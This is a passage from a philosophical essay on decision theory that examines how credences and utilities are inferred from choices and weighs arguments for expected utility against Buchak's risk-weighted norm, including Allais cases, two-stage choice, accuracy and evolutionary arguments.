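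Grandy imagined that Paul, who has just arrived at a party, says the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher with a real martini is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who tried to attribute as many true beliefs to Paul as possible would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy's interpreter instead asks what he himself would have thought in Paul's place, and concludes that Paul means the man in view and is wrong about him.

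The same principle makes Ruth easy to understand. An interpreter who is drawn to a sure $40 can see why she turns down an even chance of $100, without first deciding whether she is right. The principle also lets him attribute mistakes to her, including regular ones, if he makes them too. Prospect theory can then describe more exactly what he already knows from his own case about how people choose, so the principle of humanity fits the descriptive route well.

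But people differ, so an interpreter can go wrong by assuming that others are like him. Suppose someone weights probabilities non-linearly, as most of Bruhin's subjects did. If he assumed that a subject who weighted them linearly was like him, he would attribute to her a distortion she didn't have. Like an analyst, he needs evidence about which kind of person she is.

Stich thought that interpreters rely on other people's similarity to themselves, and in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990) he used this to explain why rationality seemed necessary for belief. If someone reasoned very differently from us, we would struggle to describe her mental states in our words. That would be a limit on our descriptions, and it wouldn't show that she lacked states that guided her behaviour or that such states had to be rational.

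### Rationality as a working assumption

Davidson once had a more modest view. In the 1950s, he and the philosopher Patrick Suppes used Ramsey's method in experiments on decision-making. Lee (2010), in *Reclaiming Davidson's Methodological Rationalism as Galilean Idealization in Psychology*, argues that they treated rationality as an idealization, as physicists do when they treat a plane as frictionless. They assumed that their subjects maximized expected utility, had transitive preferences, and kept the same credences and utilities from one gamble to the next. Without some assumptions like these, they couldn't have separated credence from utility. But they called the assumptions "greatly simplified" and thought that people's decisions could refute them. If a prediction failed, the experimenter would have to change the theory, how he applied it, or both.

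Lee finds the same method in the work of the sociologist Max Weber. To explain a panic on the stock exchange, Weber recommended first working out what investors would have done if emotion had not influenced them, then attributing to emotion whatever they did differently. He used the rational course as a baseline because it is clear and easy to reason about, not because he thought most people follow it.

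Davidson's later experiment with Merrill Carlsmith helps explain why he changed his mind. People faced the same kinds of choices over six sessions, without feedback or rewards. Their intransitive preferences gradually disappeared, and by the end everyone was close to perfectly consistent. If Davidson took each person's most frequent choice from a pair as her real preference, there were almost no inconsistencies in the data as a whole. But Ramsey's theory doesn't allow for preferences that change just because people keep choosing, and Davidson couldn't find a formal theory that explained the change. He gave up experimental psychology and later cited the result as evidence of how easily we can find a rational pattern in what people choose.

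Lee thinks he drew the wrong lesson. A model that describes people well in the long run but not at first can still be a useful idealization, and psychologists can try to improve it. If they instead make rationality a condition of having preferences, no result can count against the model.

Davidson and Suppes's experimental method shows how this can happen. They counted a person as indifferent between two options if she chose each over the other on different occasions. Suppose Ruth takes the $40 when an analyst describes the options one way, and the gamble when he describes them another way. By this rule she is indifferent, so her switch needs no explanation. Kahneman and Tversky told people the probabilities, so they didn't have to infer credences from cases of indifference and could record such switches as framing effects.

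In the 1980s Davidson tried to allow for irrationality by suggesting that a mind can have several parts, each largely rational, that may conflict with one another. Gibson (2010) argues in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity* that a mind could contain a part so irrational that the principle of charity would not apply to it.

Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, objected that Davidson asked too much of believers in another way. Davidson had argued that a creature with beliefs must understand what a belief is and that beliefs can be mistaken, which he thought required language. Suppes pointed to a dog that waits at the door because it expects its owner, and to children, who learn what is safe by crawling around long before they can talk. He also doubted that psychology differs from physics as much as Davidson claimed, since physicists also study systems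 they cannot isolate or predict with certainty.

An interpreter who treats rationality as an idealization can start by giving $40 a utility of 0.5 for Ruth, then lower it to 0.42 when the trade-off method and her judgements about improvements support that figure. He doesn't have to claim that she aims to maximize expected utility, any more than a physicist has to claim that real slopes ought to be frictionless. He can then keep expected utility for giving advice. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that he has to hold some assumptions fixed while he tests others.

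### Explaining choices without p and u

The views so far allow that Ruth's credences and utilities are states of her mind. Thoma challenges this by looking at what ordinary explanations of choice mention. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. If a decision theorist described the outcomes only as "coffee" and "tea", he would have to say that she strictly preferred each to the other. To make her preferences consistent, he must add details such as the caffeine, the meeting, whether she is late and whether the tea is running out.

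Thoma argues that preferences between such detailed outcomes explain very little. If a child says he swapped one picture card for another because he preferred the new one, we still don't know whether it was prettier, completed a set or would help him win a game. The flatmate's explanation works because it mentions a simple desire that can explain many other choices.

The detailed preferences may often not exist. On an ordinary morning Thoma is half asleep, thinks of coffee and makes some. She forms no attitude to the complete outcome of drinking coffee on a day with no meeting, when she isn't late and there is enough tea left. Yet she acts intentionally, for a reason, and in a way that serves her desires. Her choices could be consistent over time because she has learned to think twice about coffee before meetings. If some unconscious process weighs the two drinks, it could produce a choice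 without first producing a preference.

That is why she treats the preferences in a decision theorist's model as descriptions of choices. She treats the utilities and probabilities the same way, since they concern the same detailed outcomes. If she is right, neither of Buchak's routes can recover a person's real p and u. An analyst might notice that Ruth gives up money to avoid the chance of getting nothing, and infer that she wants money and especially dislikes ending up with none. This inference could explain Ruth's choices, but the analyst couldn't use it to calculate an expected utility.

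The argument seems weaker for gambles than for breakfast. An outcome like $40 is fairly simple, and Thoma allows that people may have degrees of belief and desire about simple things. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker found that people's direct judgements about improvements in money agree with utilities from prospect theory, which is some evidence that people do have such degrees.

Thoma also argues that preferences as mental states add nothing to explanation, because they differ from choices only when someone acts against them, and then they don't explain what she did. But anyone who wants to criticize a choice needs those cases. Our walker leaves her umbrella at home when she is in a hurry, and her simple desire to stay dry is enough to show that she made a mistake. A simple desire isn't enough to show that Ruth made a mistake, because whether she should have gambled depends on how much she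 wants $40.

### If coherence is only minimal

The critics don't refute all of Davidson's claim. We can make sense of Ruth partly because she prefers more money to less, would rather have a prize depend on the event she thinks more likely, and usually does what she thinks will get her what she wants. If she did none of this, it would be hard to say what she believed or wanted. But she could do all of it whether she maximized expected utility, followed Buchak's norm, or weighted probabilities as in prospect theory. So an interpreter can't tell from this minimal coherence whether $40 has a utility of 0.5 or 0.42 for her.

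It also doesn't support the fourth step of the argument, that people who are largely rational come close to the correct norm. A theorist who takes the revised-norm route can still use Buchak's norm to interpret people if there is evidence that they come close to it. But then she relies on that evidence, and the norm would be just as useful to her if it were incorrect.

She could fall back on Buchak's claim that anyone who acts aims to take the means to her ends. This is much more plausible than the claim that people are close to the correct norm, but it establishes less. Suppose a driver wants to take the fastest way home. The tunnel is fastest, but she takes the bridge because she thinks it is quicker. An observer who concluded that she was trying to take the tunnel and failing would misunderstand her. Likewise, Ruth may have her own idea of how to pursue her ends when she doesn't know what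 will happen, even if she has never put it into words. To infer what she wants from what she chooses, we need to know that idea, whether or not it is correct.

We can still use a descriptive theory to fix people's beliefs and desires, even if they aim to maximize expected utility. A golfer who misjudges the wind may send every ball to the left of her target. Someone who knows how far left the balls go can work out where she was aiming. Similarly, if Ruth tries to weight outcomes by their probabilities but always gets the weights wrong in the same way, we can use a descriptive theory to correct for the error. Both of Buchak's assumptions could then be true even though Ruth regularly violates expected utility.

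It is hard to tell someone who regularly misses a target from someone who is aiming at a different one. A golfer who learns that her shots are going left will try to correct them, unless she meant to hit them left. Savage changed his answer when he saw that it conflicted with his theory, which is some evidence that he had been aiming at expected utility all along. Other people understand the argument against their Allais choices and still stand by those choices. If they ought to maximize expected utility anyway, an interpreter can't show this by appealing to their aims.

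## Whether expected utility is the correct norm

If everyone ought to maximize expected utility, people who understand the case against their Allais choices and still stand by them may be irrational. Buchak denies that everyone must maximize it, though her norm permits doing so. A defender of expected utility therefore has to rule out the other ways of handling risk. As Meacham and Weisberg argue, a representation theorem alone isn't enough, because the dispute is about whether preferences should satisfy the theorem's axioms. Most of that dispute concerns independence, the axiom that Buchak's norm partly gives up.

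### What independence requires

Suppose you like A at least as much as B. Independence requires that, for any third thing C and any probability p, you like a p chance of A (and otherwise C) at least as much as a p chance of B (and otherwise C).

To apply this to the Allais choices, let A be $1M for certain, and let B be a 10/11 chance of $5M and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Each of the four gambles then gives an 11% chance of either A or B.

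| | 11% chance of | 89% chance of |
|---|---|---|
| L₁ | B | nothing |
| L₂ | A | nothing |
| L₃ | B | $1M |
| L₄ | A | $1M |

Independence implies that someone who likes A at least as much as B should like L₂ at least as much as L₁, and that someone who likes B at least as much as A should like L₃ at least as much as L₄. But most people prefer L₁ to L₂, and most prefer L₄ to L₃. Anyone who makes both usual choices therefore violates independence, whichever way she ranks A and B.

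The economist Paul Samuelson at first doubted expected utility, but he came to accept the independence axiom because only one outcome of a gamble ever happens. Whether you want red or white wine may depend on what you are eating, since you have the wine and the food together. But you never receive two of a gamble's possible outcomes together, so it is hard to see how one could make another more or less worth having.

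Buchak can accept that the prizes don't affect one another and still hold that the shared 89% matters, because it helps determine how unlikely the worst result is. Samuelson's argument gives her no reason to ignore the 89% unless she already agrees that only the separate results matter. Defenders of the axiom have therefore tried to show that people who violate it do badly by their own standards.

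### An Allais problem in two stages

The best-known argument of this kind is the money pump, which works against preferences that run in a circle. Someone who prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains and the mountains to home should be willing to pay a little for each swap, until she is back where she started with less money. People who follow Buchak's norm have transitive preferences, so this argument doesn't apply to them. Critics of the norm instead use a choice made in two stages.

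Buchak's example of someone who follows her norm is Rhoda, who has the risk function r(p) = p². We can give Rhoda the same utilities as before: 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M. The gambles L₃ and L₄ depend on which of 100 tickets is drawn. L₄ pays $1M on every ticket. L₃ pays $5M on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11 and $1M on the rest.

1. Before the draw, L₄ is worth 1 to Rhoda and L₃ is worth 0.9901. She plans to take L₄.
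2. Someone draws a ticket and offers to tell her, free of charge, whether it is one of the first 11. She accepts.
3. If it isn't, she gets $1M whatever she chooses.
4. If it is, L₄ still pays $1M, which is worth 1. But L₃ now offers a 10/11 chance of $5M, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She abandons her plan and takes L₃.

By acting this way, Rhoda gets exactly what she would have got by choosing L₃ at the start, although she preferred L₄.

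If she sees this coming, she will want to avoid the information, because hearing it would leave her with a gamble worth 0.9901 instead of L₄, which is worth 1. She should be willing to give up as much as 0.0099 units of utility to stay ignorant, or $9,900 if every dollar of the first million is worth the same to her.

Choosing a different risk function wouldn't help. Once a person knows that the ticket is one of the first 11, L₁ and L₃ both offer a 10/11 chance of $5M, and L₂ and L₄ both offer $1M for certain. If she then prefers the million, she will abandon a plan to take L₁, and if she prefers the chance of $5M, she will abandon a plan to take L₄. So if she considers only what she can still get at each stage, and makes both Allais choices, she has one plan that she won't carry out.

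Expected utility maximizers don't have this problem. Before the draw, the difference in expected utility between L₃ and L₄ is 0.11 times what it will be if they learn that the ticket is one of the first 11. The two differences always have the same sign, so the news can't reverse their preference.

Expected utility maximizers also have no reason to avoid free information. Our walker has a credence of 0.4 in rain, and without a forecast her best option is to take the umbrella, which is worth 7. With a perfect forecast she could leave it at home on dry days, and her expected utility would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximizes expected utility and updates her credences in the standard way. In 1988 Peter Wakker argued that people who violate independence will sometimes avoid such evidence.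 Peter Hammond argued that year that only expected utility maximizers can be sure of following through on any plan that seems best at the outset.

### Refusing to listen

Buchak agrees that Rhoda is irrational if she follows her preferences at each stage without thinking ahead. But Rhoda could be a sophisticated chooser, who predicts what she will later do and makes the best choice given that prediction. Ulysses does this when he has his crew tie him to the mast, because he expects the sirens' song to change what he wants.

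The critics can make sophistication look disadvantageous by adding a bonus for anyone who accepts the information. Suppose the bonus is worth 0.005 units of utility. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to Rhoda before the draw.

| | She later keeps to L₄ | She later switches to L₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Take the information and the bonus | 1.005 | 0.9951 |
| Refuse both and take L₄ | 1 | 1 |

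Rhoda knows she would switch, so she refuses the bonus and gets 1. Taking the bonus and then keeping L₄ would have given her 1.005. Rachael Briggs argues that this strategy was available to Rhoda because she was able to take each step. Buchak replies that the whole strategy was never available at any one time, because before the draw Rhoda can't yet make her later choice, and after the draw she can no longer accept the bonus.

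On the view of agency behind this reply, Rhoda before the draw and Rhoda after it are like two people. Each does the best she can given what the other will do, but the result is worse for both than one they could have reached together. This often happens to separate people, and most theorists don't conclude that any of them is irrational.

The information could also harm Rhoda from her earlier point of view. If she hears it, she will end up with nothing instead of $1M on ticket 11, and with $4M more on tickets 1 to 10. She turned down exactly this trade when she preferred L₄ to L₃, so it isn't surprising that she turns it down again when it comes as information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak defends paying to avoid evidence by distinguishing epistemic from instrumental rationality. More evidence may be good for Rhoda's beliefs without being a good means to her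 ends.

Still, this reply concedes a good deal. Ulysses has to guard against a song that will change his desires, but Rhoda will want the same things after the draw as before, and will only have gained a true belief. If she must treat her later self as unreliable just because she is about to learn something, her attitude to risk makes it harder for her to act as one person over time.

### Keeping to the plan

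Rhoda could instead be resolute, which means choosing a strategy at the outset and sticking to it. She then accepts the information and the bonus, learns that the ticket is one of the first 11, and still takes the million. She gets 1.005 million and has no reason to avoid the information.

But when she takes the million, she values the gamble at 1.65 and the million at about 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is hard to see how someone could choose against her preferences just because she planned to. If keeping to a plan matters to her, her ranking of the options should already reflect that. Then she isn't acting against her preferences, and the outcomes need redescribing.

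Mark Machina gave a well-known defence of letting past risks matter in 1989. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Abigail wins, and Benjamin asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She answers that he has had his chance. Her refusal seems sensible, even though she wanted a coin toss a minute ago.

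Defenders of expected utility can say that giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from just giving it to her. This is plausible for the mother, because people care about fairness. It is less clear what Rhoda could care about that would make her turn down an excellent gamble because of 89 tickets that nobody drew.

An interpreter has a further reason to care which kind of chooser Rhoda is, because he can infer her desires from a choice only if he knows what plan she was carrying out. Suppose she is resolute, and he sees her take $1M over a 10/11 chance of $5M. If he knows her risk function but not her plan, he will conclude that (10/11)² × u($5M) is less than 1, and so that u($5M) is below 1.21, when it is actually 2.

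Both replies are coherent, and Buchak allows that resolute choice may be the better one for anyone who thinks that a person at different times is more unified than a group of people. But followers of her norm sometimes have to avoid information or act against what they now prefer, which expected utility maximizers never have to do. This is a real advantage of expected utility, but it makes other norms irrational only if a rational person's later preferences must always agree with her earlier plans, which is close to what independence already requires.

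### Values as estimates

In 2015 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew offered an argument that doesn't depend on choices over time. He proposed that the value a person gives an option should be an estimate of the utility it will actually bring her. He judged estimates by how close they are to the truth, measured by the square of the error.

In Buchak's example, a bet on heads pays 100 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting is worth 50 either way. Rhoda values each bet at 0.5² × 100 = 25. Eulalie, who maximizes expected utility, values each at 50.

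| If the coin lands heads | True value | Eulalie's squared error | Rhoda's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 100 | 50² = 2,500 | 75² = 5,625 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 50² = 2,500 | 25² = 625 |
| No bet | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5,000 | 6,250 |

If the coin lands tails, the first two rows swap and the totals stay the same, so Rhoda's estimates are further from the truth than Eulalie's however the coin lands. Roughly, this is because the two bets together always pay 100, but Rhoda's values for them add up to only 50. Pettigrew proved that for anyone who, like Rhoda, doesn't value options at their expected utility, some set of expected utilities will be closer to the truth in every state.

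Rhoda doesn't lose anything by this. She chooses not to bet, which is as good a choice as any by Eulalie's standards too. Her estimates do score worse than Eulalie's in every state, but Buchak denies that Rhoda should care about this. Rhoda thinks it matters more to be right about bad results than about good ones, so she wouldn't count all errors equally. The result also depends on squaring the errors. If we simply add them up, both women are off by 100 in total.

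Buchak's more basic reply is that decision theory ranks options as means to a person's ends, and that a number used for this purpose needn't be an estimate. An engineer who expects lorries of 20 tonnes may build a bridge to carry 40 without misjudging the lorries' weight. Likewise, Rhoda's best estimate of the bet's value can be 50 even if she treats it as worth 25 when she chooses.

Pettigrew could ask why a person should act on any number other than her best estimate of what she will get, given that utility already measures everything she wants from the result. That is a fair question, but it is the one the two sides disagreed about from the start. Buchak admits that her view has a drawback. If it is right, we can't describe a rational person as simply trying to estimate accurately how good her options will turn out to be.

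### The long run

The oldest argument for maximizing an average is that doing so gives better results in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of the two main kinds of argument for expected utility, along with representation theorems. If you take the same gamble many times, your average result will almost certainly be close to its expected value, so someone who always takes the option with the higher average will almost certainly end up ahead.

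Buchak reports that this argument has fallen out of favour. One reason is that many choices are made only once. Our walker's stroll without an umbrella will be worth either 10 or 0, never the average of 6. She would get about 6 per walk over a thousand similar walks, but she needs a reason to base today's choice on walks she isn't taking.

Repetition also doesn't help a person who can't keep gambling. Buchak gives the example of someone who risks her last dollar for an even chance of two dollars and won't be able to eat if she loses. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli dealt with cases like this by averaging the utility of money instead of the money itself. But even when outcomes are measured in utility, a large loss can end the series before the later gambles that were supposed to make up for it.

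Even when gambles repeat, the argument gives Rhoda little reason to change her norm. Suppose she values money linearly. She would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200, which is worth −$25 to her. A hundred such bets would bring in $5,000 on average, with less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money overall. If she considers the bets together, she values the series at about $4,150 and accepts it.

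A colleague of Samuelson's turned down this bet but said he would take a hundred of them. In 1963 Samuelson proved that this was inconsistent for an expected utility maximizer who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the hundred bets. Under Buchak's norm it can be consistent. So the long-run argument is a good reason to accept the hundred bets, which both norms recommend. It applies to a single bet only if Rhoda ought to see that bet as one of many in her life. Perhaps she should, but then Buchak's norm, applied to all her prospects at once, usually comes close to expected utility.

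### Whether choices can count against a norm

None of these arguments gives everyone a conclusive reason to accept expected utility. Buchak still thinks arguments about the correct norm, rather than empirical findings, should decide between the two routes.

Economists have not always distinguished the descriptive and normative uses of expected utility. *The normative decision theory in economics* (Małecka 2019) describes how many of them first treated it mainly as an explanation of behaviour, then kept it as a theory of how people ought to choose after Allais and others produced choices that didn't fit. The historian of economics Wade Hands has suggested that this shift may have been defensive. But Samuelson was defending the independence axiom as a norm before Allais presented his problem in Paris, which complicates the story. Even if its supporters adopted a theory as a norm for bad reasons,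 it can still be the correct one.

Allais objected that if every choice that violates expected utility is irrational by definition, no choice can count as evidence against the theory. He wanted a standard of rationality that didn't presuppose the theory, and his own required a person to have consistent ends, use suitable means and respect stochastic dominance. The usual Allais choices meet this standard, so on his view they are evidence that expected utility is too strict a norm.

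The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2000 that decision theorists went on to do roughly what Allais had asked. They revised expected utility in response to choices that violated independence but seemed rational by a minimal standard. When choices violated transitivity, they built descriptive theories but didn't accept them as theories of rational choice. Guala called this process "normative falsification".

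Małecka thinks the phrase contradicts itself, because falsifying a theory means testing it against data. A theorist who decides that a choice is a reasonable counterexample is comparing the theory with his own idea of rationality, which is not an empirical test. She seems right. The experiment supplies the example, but the example would be just as good an objection if Allais had made it up and nobody had ever chosen that way. The objection also wouldn't satisfy a defender of expected utility, who can say that a minimal standard of rationality ought to include independence.

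Małecka also doubts that economists need normative theories of decision at all. People who want to be altruistic can use a theory of altruism to work out how, and people who want to be rational in one particular sense can use expected utility in the same way. If expected utility has no more authority than this, Rhoda can reply that she doesn't want to be rational in that sense, and an analyst on the descriptive route has no further criticism of her.

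### Success and evolution

Buchak does allow that if people diverge wildly from expected utility, their general success is a reason to reexamine the norm. She reasons that a person who kept choosing poor means to her ends would probably not achieve many of them.

But people may succeed despite departing from expected utility. Most of us get through life despite making mistakes in arithmetic, and that is no reason to doubt the rules of arithmetic. If the second analyst is right about Ruth's utilities, she gives up about $8 when she takes $40 over an even chance of $100. She could do this every week and still live well. To learn anything from people's success, we would have to compare those who depart from expected utility with similar people who don't.

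In 2014 Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman reported an experiment in which more than a thousand Dutch adults made a series of risky choices. People whose choices were more consistent had more wealth, even after allowing for differences in income and education. But the experiment measured consistency by whether a person's choices fitted any stable ranking of the options. Expected utility and Buchak's norm both require such a ranking, so the result doesn't favour either. Wealthier people may also have been more consistent because they had more practice with such choices.

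In decision theory, a person succeeds to the extent that she gets what she wants, weighted by how much she wants it. This creates a more basic difficulty for using success to choose a norm, because measuring success requires her utilities, and the two analysts disagree about how to infer them. We could measure success by income or length of life instead, but then we would be assuming what her ends are.

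Evolution might seem to offer a standard of success that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. Buchak cites a 2007 paper by Samir Okasha for the argument that humans did not evolve to maximize expected utility. Natural selection can favour something else when, for example, a whole population shares the same risks, a case William Cooper and Robert Kaplan analysed in 1982.

Suppose some animals breed once a year and then die. Each can live in a safe place and have three offspring, or in a risky place and have seven in a wet year and one in a dry year. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and the weather is the same for all the animals. The table shows the average factor by which each kind of animal multiplies.

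| Inherited strategy | Wet year | Dry year | Over one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safe place | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Always choose the risky place | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Choose the risky place 3 times in 8, at random | 4.5 | 2.25 | 10.1 |

The risky place gives four offspring a year on average and the safer one gives three, but animals that always choose the risky place fall behind, and those that choose at random do best. An expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers a random choice between two options to both of the options, because the expected utility of the random choice is an average of theirs and can't be higher than both. So if utility is number of offspring, selection favours animals that violate expected utility theory.

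A defender of expected utility can answer by redefining utility as an animal's number of offspring divided by the population average for that year. In a population that chooses at random, the place that yields seven offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year then has utilities of 1.56 and 0.44. The place that yields three in either year has utilities of 0.67 and 1.33. Both places have an expected utility of exactly 1, so an animal that picks between them at random does maximize expected utility.

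At most, the example undermines the idea that natural selection must have made us maximize expected utility in terms of whatever we happen to want. It doesn't show how anyone ought to choose. Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and Ruth may not want any. She would have no reason to be pleased with choices that left her many descendants but served her own aims badly.

### Norms and considered judgement

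Experiments would be more relevant if norms depended on what people accept after reflection. The philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed something like this for logic in the 1950s. We give up a rule if it leads to inferences we aren't willing to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. He thought that rules and inferences that fit together have all the justification there is. In 1981 L. Jonathan Cohen concluded that psychologists couldn't show ordinary people to be irrational in their basic reasoning, because the standards come from ordinary people's intuitions.

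On this view, studies in which people review their own choices are evidence about the norm. They give independence little support, since the people Herweg and colleagues tested in Bonn were far more willing to adopt stochastic dominance than the part of independence that the Allais choices violate. Someone who follows Goodman could reasonably agree with Buchak that rationality requires dominance but leaves independence optional.

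But people can accept bad rules even after thinking about them. In 1980, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett objected to Goodman that many people believe a coin is more likely to land heads after a run of tails, and that some would endorse the principle behind this belief if asked. Their agreement wouldn't make the coin more likely to land heads. If common practice can't make a rule of prediction correct, it is hard to see why it should make a rule of choice correct.

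The comparison isn't perfect. A person who believes in runs of luck will lose money to someone who doesn't, and we can show her the results of a thousand tosses. There is no such test for how much the worst outcome ought to count. If Ruth understands her options and knows what she wants, an analyst can't point to a fact about the coin that she has got wrong. Her considered judgement may therefore deserve more weight here than on a question about chances.

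A follower of Goodman could also count only the judgements of people who have heard the best arguments on both sides. This would exclude most people who believe in runs of luck. It would also make the experiments less important, since people's answers would then matter because of the arguments behind them, and we could assess those arguments directly.

Buchak is mostly right that findings can't settle which norm is correct, but they can weaken the support for a norm. Theorists often defend independence by claiming that any reasonable person will accept it once she understands it. This is a prediction about people, and the experiments are evidence against it. They aren't evidence against the argument from Rhoda's abandoned plan, which would be just as good or bad if every participant in Bonn had rejected the axiom. Buchak also relies on a prediction when she cites people's readiness to give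 up circular preferences but not their Allais choices. If later studies found that people gave up both equally readily, she would lose that evidence, but she could still argue that taking the means to one's ends leaves open how much the worst outcome should count.
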